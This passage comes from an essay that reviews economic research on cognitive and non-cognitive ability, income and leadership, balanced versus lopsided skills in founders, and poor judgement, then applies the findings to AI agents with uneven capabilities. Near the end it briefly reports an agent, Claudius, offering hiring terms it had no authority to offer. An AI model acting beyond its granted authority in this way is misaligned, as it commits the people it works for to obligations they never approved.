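Suppose 3,000 people have salaries that depend only on ability. The least able thousand earn €30,000, the middle thousand €45,000 and the most able thousand €60,000. Then 1% of each group, chosen by luck, move into jobs that pay €200,000. Average income still rises with ability, by nearly €15,000 from each group to the next. But the 30 best-paid people include ten from each group, so they are less able on average than the people earning €60,000. The top Swedish earners score well above average, so their success can't be pure luck, but a smaller amount of luck could flatten the curve relating ability to income.

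Other Swedish research supports this explanation. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes two analyses of the same kind of military records. One found that the link between ability and income was generally stronger in the upper half of the income distribution than in the lower half, though strongest in the bottom tenth. The other grouped men by test score and found that earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers and at a similar rate in all the other groups. Neither analysis suggests that income stops rising with ability beyond some level.

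### Finland and Norway

The Swedish plateau did not appear in neighbouring countries. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the Swedish calculation with records of about 336,000 Finnish men. The two countries' curves looked very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above it, the Swedish curve flattened and the Finnish one steepened. At the 80th percentile of earnings, the average Finnish man was at about the 60th percentile of ability. This rose to about the 68th at the 90th percentile of earnings and to the 80th in the top percentile.

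Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later added data from Norway. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they studied over 350,000 men in each country and found very similar patterns. Men in the top percentile of earnings scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. That is close to the Swedish plateau, so the countries differ more in how far their highest earners outscore other well-paid men than in how able those highest earners are.

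The difference between Sweden and its neighbours needs a separate explanation, because Terviö also started with earnings and then looked at ability. Able Swedish business owners may take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records miss. Future top earners in Sweden may also have tried less hard on the test. Terviö could not think of a reason why the two economies would really reward ability so differently.

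*IQ & Income*, a blog post by persistentruminator, suggests that ability raises income late in a career and that the Swedish averages include too many early years. The Swedish charts appear to show average ability still rising slightly with income among the best-paid men who had worked for 20 years. But Terviö describes both studies as measuring earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, which would make this explanation unlikely.

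In the Finnish and Norwegian data, Bratsberg and colleagues found that some men with high reasoning scores earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores. At first sight, reasoning looks necessary for a very high income but not sufficient.

An ordinary correlation would produce nearly the same pattern, though. Suppose ability and earnings both follow bell curves and are related just strongly enough for the top 1% of earners to average one standard deviation above the mean in ability. Then only about one top earner in 600 would come from the lowest-scoring 4% of men, even if a low score never ruled anyone out.

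The spread of scores is slightly better evidence for a minimum. In Finland, the middle half of top earners' scores spans 0.9 standard deviations, while the same calculation predicts about 1.3, so low scorers may be even rarer at the top than the correlation implies. But the test has a maximum score, and 29% of the top earners were in its highest band, so the spread may be narrow partly because the test doesn't separate the most able men.

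Ability matters more in some kinds of work, such as invention. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median.

### Persistence and social skill

The Swedish military also assessed conscripts' non-cognitive skills, such as persistence, social skill and emotional stability. A psychologist interviewed each man for about 25 minutes and rated how well he would cope with military service, including combat. These ratings matter here because social skill and persistence help people gain others' trust and keep a job.

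In *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, Lindqvist and Vestman (2011) compared these ratings with the men's later success. Their 2009 working paper covers 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974. The table shows how the outcomes change when a man scores one standard deviation higher on one skill and the same on the other.

| Outcome in 2006 | Higher cognitive skill | Higher non-cognitive skill |
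|---|---|---|
| Wages | 5% higher | 9% higher |
| Chance of receiving unemployment support | 1.1 points lower | 3.3 points lower |
| Chance of being in the lowest-earning tenth | 0.2 points lower | 4.7 points lower |

Low non-cognitive skill hurts earnings most at the bottom of the earnings distribution. If the last effect is constant across the range of skill, a man two standard deviations below average in non-cognitive skill has about a 19% chance of being in the lowest-earning tenth, nearly twice the usual 10%. The same shortfall in cognitive skill raises the chance by less than half a percentage point. Lindqvist and Vestman attribute this partly to Sweden's union-negotiated wages. An employer who can't pay an unproductive worker less may not hire him at all, so even a small weakness can leave him with no income.

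Cognitive skill becomes more important at higher levels of skill and earnings. In the 2011 article, it predicted wages among skilled workers, and earnings above the median, better than non-cognitive skill did. Managers were an exception, because their pay depended more on non-cognitive skill. They also had more non-cognitive skill than other qualified workers, and slightly less cognitive skill.

The comparison of wages probably understates the value of reasoning. Strenze found that test scores predict education much better than income, but Lindqvist and Vestman compared men with the same education, which left out the part of the benefit that comes from getting a degree.

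The interviews may also have measured more than personality. Psychologists saw each man's cognitive test result and school grades before rating him, so a good academic record could have raised the rating. Different psychologists gave fairly consistent ratings, however. When 30 listened to recordings of the same interviews, their ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

In *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues found that Swedish employers paid more and more for non-cognitive skill relative to cognitive skill between 1992 and 2013, especially in the private sector and in the best-paid jobs. Lindqvist and Vestman's results for 2006 may therefore understate how much social skill and persistence are worth in those jobs today.

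### Chief executives and politicians

Chief executives direct far more money than they earn, so studying them tests influence better than studying income does. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used military test results from more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, or about 0.95 standard deviations above average. This is close to the plateau that Keuschnigg and colleagues found among top earners.

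Many men score in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but very few of them ever run a large company. Chief executives stood out more when Adams and colleagues combined cognitive skill, non-cognitive skill and height, which put the median executive in the top 5%. The executives had about the same cognitive ability as doctors but scored about half a standard deviation higher in non-cognitive skill.

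This suggests that boards look at more than reasoning ability, and that being fairly good at several things may count for more than being exceptional at one. But the combination also includes height, which isn't needed to run a company, so some of the traits may help people get chosen without making them better at the job.

Swedish politicians show a similar pattern. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found that municipal politicians and members of parliament scored higher on average than the population in both cognitive ability and leadership potential. The politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, so their advantage did not come only from having successful parents.

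Among people already in prestigious positions, cognitive ability seems to explain little about who ranks highest. Linköping University (2023), describing the plateau study, reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities. Better reasoning apparently doesn't explain why judges have far more power over other people's lives than accountants do.

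### Family, luck and ambition

All these studies observe people instead of changing their abilities, so the correlations don't show how much a person would gain from reasoning better. Strenze describes three explanations for the link between test scores and success. Able people may succeed because they solve problems better. Prosperous parents may raise both their children's scores and their children's chances of success. Or high scorers may succeed because some universities and employers select people with tests that resemble IQ tests.

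The evidence supports the first two explanations. Test scores predict success even among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes, and family background also matters among people with similar scores. Researchers have hardly tested the third explanation. If it is correct, part of the apparent reward for ability is a reward for passing an entrance test.

Inheritance also complicates the link between ability and success. According to Strenze, genes account for about half of the differences in test scores, and some of the same genes seem to affect success. But researchers disagree about whether those genes work mainly through intelligence or through traits such as health and personality. Parents also pass on money, which can make a person wealthy regardless of ability.

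Luck probably matters most at the very top. One of the plateau study's researchers says that luck and social background probably play a major role there (University of Amsterdam, 2023). Early success can also lead to more success, as when a first promotion makes the next one easier to get. Two equally able people can end up far apart because one had a better start.

Working in the right industry can have a similar effect. In *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, Böhm used Swedish data on both kinds of skill and found no evidence that the talent of finance workers had improved, even though their pay had risen extraordinarily. Böhm concludes that they were capturing rising rents, meaning pay above what it would take to attract people of their ability.

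Test scores are also a poor guide to what people want. Zagorsky joked that university car parks contain many old, cheap cars and few Porsches, although professors tend to be very smart. Many professors could presumably have earned more elsewhere but chose not to. Their modest incomes reflect what they want rather than a missing skill, and researchers can't distinguish the two from test scores and income alone.

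Opportunity is just as hard to measure in these records. The military data cover almost only men, and the plateau study is also limited to one country. According to the review of cognitive outcomes, the link between ability and earnings is reportedly stronger among women and disadvantaged minorities. One possible reason is that people who face discrimination depend more on qualifications to get a good job, while others can rely on family connections or an employer's goodwill.

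## Human studies of uneven skills and poor judgement

Studies of income and leadership mostly compare people with different levels of ability. A better way to judge the effect of a jagged profile is to compare people with even abilities to people who are strong at one thing and weak at another. Economists have done this mainly by studying business founders, because they need many skills at once.

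### The jack-of-all-trades model

In *Entrepreneurship* (2003), a draft of an article published in 2005, Lazear imagines two people who both scored 1200 on the SAT, an American university entrance test. One got 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part, and the other got 600 in each. According to his theory, the second person is more likely to found a business.

In the model, each person has two skills, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and chooses between two careers. A specialist is paid for the stronger skill, while a founder's income depends on the weaker one:

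$$\text{specialist's income}=\max(x_1,x_2)\qquad \text{founder's income}=\lambda\,\min(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the premium the market pays founders. A person does better as a founder if $\lambda$ is greater than their stronger skill divided by their weaker one. The table compares a lopsided person, with skills of 9 and 3, with a balanced person, with skills of 6 and 6.

| Premium | Lopsided specialist | Lopsided founder | Balanced specialist | Balanced founder |
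|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

The balanced person gains from founding a business at any premium above 1, but the lopsided person gains only at a premium above 3. At a premium of 2, the balanced founder earns 12, more than the lopsided person can earn in either career.

The weak skill strictly caps income only for founders. If the lopsided person's stronger skill rose from 9 to 90 at a premium of 2, they would still earn 6 as a founder, but their income as a specialist would rise to 90.

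The premium depends on how many founders the market needs and how many people have sufficiently balanced skills. Åstebro and Thompson (2009), in *Entrepreneurs*, consider two unrelated skills, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the market needs one person in ten to be a founder, the premium settles at 1.11, and only people whose weaker skill is at least 90% of their stronger one start businesses. Balance also becomes rarer as a business requires more skills. On the same assumptions, a premium of 2 would attract half of all people to a business that requires two skills, but only about 6% to one that requires five.

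A founder can hire people, but Lazear argues that founders still need to know enough about each field to judge the applicants. In the full version of the model, a firm's output is

$$Q\bigl(\min(y_1,y_2)\bigr)\,f(Y_1,Y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the founder's own skills and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the amounts of each skill the firm hires. The founder's weaker skill therefore affects how much everyone else produces. This is more pessimistic than the O-ring examples, in which a good salesperson fully replaces a founder who can't sell.

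Lazear describes the strict maximum and minimum as a convenient simplification. Less strict rules would also make balanced people more likely to found businesses, so evidence about who becomes a founder can't show that the weakest skill sets a hard limit.

### Varied careers and restless people

Lazear tested the theory on the careers of about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school. Graduates who had held fewer than three roles before starting a job were founders 3% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had held more than 16. Older people have had time for more roles, which explains part of the difference. But even in a group with similar experience, the founding rate was 2.9% for those with more roles than the median and 1.5% for the rest.

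The roles people held before a job predicted founding a business more than four times as strongly as the roles they held afterwards. This suggests that varied work prepares people to run a business and isn't only a sign that they are versatile. Business school graduates who had concentrated on one subject also founded fewer businesses.

However, the number of roles someone has held does not measure their skill. Åstebro and Thompson suggest that some people just like variety, and cite a psychologist who called the urge to keep changing jobs the "hobo syndrome". Such people might start businesses for the same reason and accept a lower income in return. Founders with varied careers should therefore earn more if varied work builds useful skills, but less if it reflects a taste for variety.

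Åstebro and Thompson surveyed 830 Canadian inventors and 300 other people. Among those who had owned a business, people who had changed profession at least five times had a household income 11% lower than comparable people who had stayed in one profession. People who had changed industry that often had an income 8% lower if they had owned a business and 15% lower if they had not.

These results favour the taste-for-variety explanation, but household income can include a partner's earnings, and the survey didn't record the order of events, so some people may have changed profession because their business failed. In Lazear's data, graduates who stayed longer with each employer were more likely to become founders, which also counts against restlessness as an explanation.

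Varied work experience may help with one part of a job and hurt another. Åstebro and Yong (2016) studied 770 inventors who had brought their own inventions to market in *Invention Quality and Entrepreneurial Earnings*. Inventors with more varied work histories had better inventions, but those who had worked in fewer industries earned more.

*Risk, Balanced Skills and Entrepreneurship* (2011) argues that cautious people acquire a balanced set of skills, but their caution makes them less likely to start a business. If so, studies that don't account for caution underestimate how much balanced skills encourage people to start one.

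### Balanced abilities and income

*If you are so smart, why aren't you an entrepreneur?* (Hartog, van Praag and van der Sluis, 2009) avoided some of these problems by using test scores instead of career histories. The researchers followed 6,111 Americans who had taken ability tests between the ages of 15 and 23, and compared their verbal, mathematical, technical, clerical and social abilities with their later income. Many had been both employees and self-employed, so the researchers could compare the same person's income in both kinds of work.

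People whose abilities were one standard deviation more uneven earned about 3% less in self-employment, while unevenness made no difference to their income as employees. The first result supports Lazear's model. The second only partly does, because for a given total ability, a more uneven person has a higher best skill, so the model predicts that they earn more as an employee.

The penalty for uneven abilities is small compared with the benefit of general ability. One standard deviation more of general ability was associated with about 14% more income from self-employment. If the two effects are additive, less than half a standard deviation of extra general ability could offset abilities two standard deviations more uneven than average. Within the ordinary human range, unevenness seems to lower the return on strong skills rather than impose a ceiling.

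The measures have limits, though. Hartog and colleagues measured social ability by asking people a single question about how shy they had been at age six. They also counted as entrepreneurs many self-employed people who may never need to build a team, such as independent bookkeepers.

Contrary to Lazear's model, balance also failed to predict who became self-employed. Hartog and colleagues suggest that people don't choose self-employment mainly for the money. But Aldén, Hammarstedt and Neuman (2017), in *All about balance?*, used Swedish military records and found that men with balanced skills were more likely to be self-employed and tended to earn more from it. Both studies link balance to higher income in self-employment, but the evidence on who chooses it is mixed.

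### Teams of schoolchildren

A partner might supply a skill that a founder lacks. Rosendahl Huber, Sloof and Van Praag (2014), in *Jacks-of-All-Trades?*, tested this in a Dutch school programme where final-year primary pupils ran a mock business selling friendship bracelets. Real founders can almost never be randomly assigned to teams, but here the researchers could divide 1,131 pupils into 179 teams according to their mathematical and verbal scores.

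Some teams consisted of children who were about equally good at mathematics and language. Others combined children who were better at mathematics with children who were better at language, so the team as a whole was balanced even though its members weren't. The teams of balanced children performed significantly better, so combining different specialists did not make up for the lack of balanced individuals.

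Poor coordination is one possible explanation. IZA, the German institute that published the paper, reported more conflict in the mixed teams than in the balanced ones. But teams made up only of verbal specialists also argued a lot, so differences in skill weren't the only cause.

Teams made up only of mathematics specialists did not perform significantly worse than the balanced teams, which fits the theory less well. A bracelet business may depend more on arithmetic than on language, so the children's verbal weakness may have hardly mattered.

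The experiment is strong evidence about these children but weaker evidence about adult founders, who can choose and replace their partners and who know more about their own weaknesses. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that two people with complementary skills will work as well as one person with both sets of skills.

### Social skill makes reasoning more valuable

Employees also benefit from combining skills. *The Increasing Complementarity between Cognitive and Social Skills* (Weinberger, 2010) compared white American men who finished high school in 1972 with those who finished in 1992. Seven years after high school, men who had led a student club, publication or performing arts group earned more than their classmates, by 5% in the earlier group and 10% in the later one.

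The growing demand for cognitive skill in the 1980s and 1990s benefited only men who were strong in both cognitive and social skills. Nearly all the growth in young men's employment in complex-skill jobs came from jobs that required both, such as management and medicine.

Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found a similar pattern in American data. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the workforce, while jobs that require a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Social skill also predicted wages and full-time work better for people who started their careers in the mid-2000s than for those who started in the mid-1980s.

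Deming explains this with a model in which workers divide up tasks and exchange the results. Cognitive skill raises what each worker produces, and social skill reduces what is lost in the exchange. If poor communication wastes a fifth of each worker's output, a worker who produces 10 units loses 2 and one who produces 20 loses 4. The more productive worker therefore has more to gain from better social skill.

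These results show that a weak skill can lower the return on a strong one, though not every weakness does. Deming found that cognitive and social skills raised each other's value, but found no such relationship between cognitive skill and other common measures of personality and motivation. The results don't show a cap, and human reasoning ability may not vary enough to reveal one.

### Lopsided talents

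An uneven profile may do little harm if people choose work that suits it. Psychologists call the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores "ability tilt". Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) spent more than 25 years following 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1% as young adolescents. Those with a tilt towards mathematics were more likely to get patents or scientific posts, and those with a verbal tilt were more likely to publish novels or get posts in the humanities.

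The total of the two scores also helped predict how much people achieved, while the tilt between them mainly predicted the field they achieved it in. This fits the specialist side of Lazear's model, in which a person with skills of 9 and 3 does well by finding work that pays for the stronger skill.

However, the people in this study probably had few serious weaknesses. A child in the top 1% who is better at mathematics than at language can usually still write a clear email. The study shows that very able people can succeed with uneven strengths, but it doesn't show that they could succeed with a severe weakness, such as a scientist being unable to remember last week's experiment.

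### Judgement and intelligence

Judgement could be weak even in someone who reasons very well. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) measured it with seven kinds of decision task. Some tested whether people knew how much they knew, whether they gave up on bad investments, and whether their choices changed when the same facts were worded differently. The researchers also asked about bad outcomes in people's lives, from missed flights to bankruptcy.

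People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes, and the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and social background. Decision-making skill therefore seems partly separate from what intelligence tests measure. But the outcomes were self-reported, and the study didn't train anyone to decide better, so it can't show how many of the bad outcomes better judgement would have prevented.

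The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes the stronger claim that people can be both intelligent and persistently irrational. Stanovich and West (2008) found that many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability among university students. More able students were, for example, about as likely as others to favour arguments for their own side. They were better at avoiding some other errors, particularly when this required noticing that an intuitive answer broke a rule of logic. The students varied less in ability than the general population, which makes any relationship between ability and bias harder to detect.

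This separation matters most where a person can act on a bad judgement repeatedly. Barber and Odean (2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 American households at a discount stockbroker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $19,100 at 11.4% and $26,900 at 17.9%.

Before costs, the active traders' returns were similar to those of people who rarely traded, so they lost out mainly by paying to trade so often. Barber and Odean attribute the frequent trading to overconfidence, but they observed trades, not beliefs, and some people may trade for fun. In a second study in 2001, they found that men traded 45% more than women and lost more to trading. They expected this because earlier research had found men to be more overconfident about money.

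Trading costs have fallen a great deal since the 1990s, so the same habits would cost less today. The losses were also much smaller than in the Kelly example, where overconfidence typically wipes out nearly all of an agent's money. Most of these households bought shares without borrowing, so their savings still grew in a rising market despite their poor judgement.

### From people to agents

AI models can be much more uneven than the people in these studies. People who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others. The highest correlation between any two of the four cognitive tests Hartog and colleagues used was 0.60. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 1,300 would have scores on the two tests at least three standard deviations apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap that large between its mathematics and visual reasoning scores.

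The 3% penalty for uneven abilities is almost no help in estimating what an AI agent would lose, because it comes from people whose weakest skills were usually good enough to hold a job. Hardly anyone in such samples has the kind of weakness seen in an agent that forgets its own staff policy, and the penalty for a weakness that severe could be far larger.

The gap can also close much faster in AI models than in people. Gemini 3 Pro's two scores were 1.8 standard deviations apart, and about 4% of people would have a gap at least that large. People may take years to improve a weak skill, while a developer can improve it in every copy of a model at once. But a developer may not want to. In Lazear's model, people who plan to be specialists invest only in the skill they will sell. A company that earns most of its money from coding has a similar reason to keep improving its model's coding and not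 its shopkeeping.

The findings on ability tilt probably apply even more strongly to agents. A person has one working life and has to choose between careers, while an owner can run thousands of copies of an agent on the task it does best. If there is enough demand for that work, the copies could together earn far more than any individual specialist. Copying doesn't solve the founder's problem, however, because every copy has the same weak skill.

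Combining different models, or a model with a person, might solve the problem of uneven skills. The experiment with schoolchildren is poor evidence against this, since software can exchange complete records in seconds and presumably doesn't become uncooperative when upset. Deming's reasoning is more relevant, because it applies to any team that loses some output when it hands over work. If a stronger model loses the same share of its output in each handover, it loses more in total, so better communication becomes more valuable as the model improves.

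Lazear's point about judging applicants also applies to agents. Claudius tried to hire a security guard on terms it had no authority to offer, and agents in other tests accepted help from weaker models. An agent that can't tell good work from bad will have trouble buying the skill it lacks, however much money it has. Lazear's model treats the weakest skill as a strict limit, but that is an assumption for both people and agents.

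The cost of overtrading depends on arithmetic, not human psychology. An agent with no special insight that pays a fee on every trade will fall behind the market just as a household does, and it can trade far more often. The link between decision-making skill and life outcomes is harder to apply to AI models because it describes differences between people. It shows that good reasoning doesn't guarantee good judgement in people, but only tests of AI models can settle whether the same is true of them.

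Unlike agents, the adults in the human studies could sign a lease, own a company and open a bank account, and most had years of personal history that a lender or customer could check. Even an agent with perfectly balanced skills would have none of this in its own name, so its income as a founder could be low for reasons unrelated to its weakest skill. An owner can let an agent use the owner's legal identity and reputation, as Andon does for Luna.
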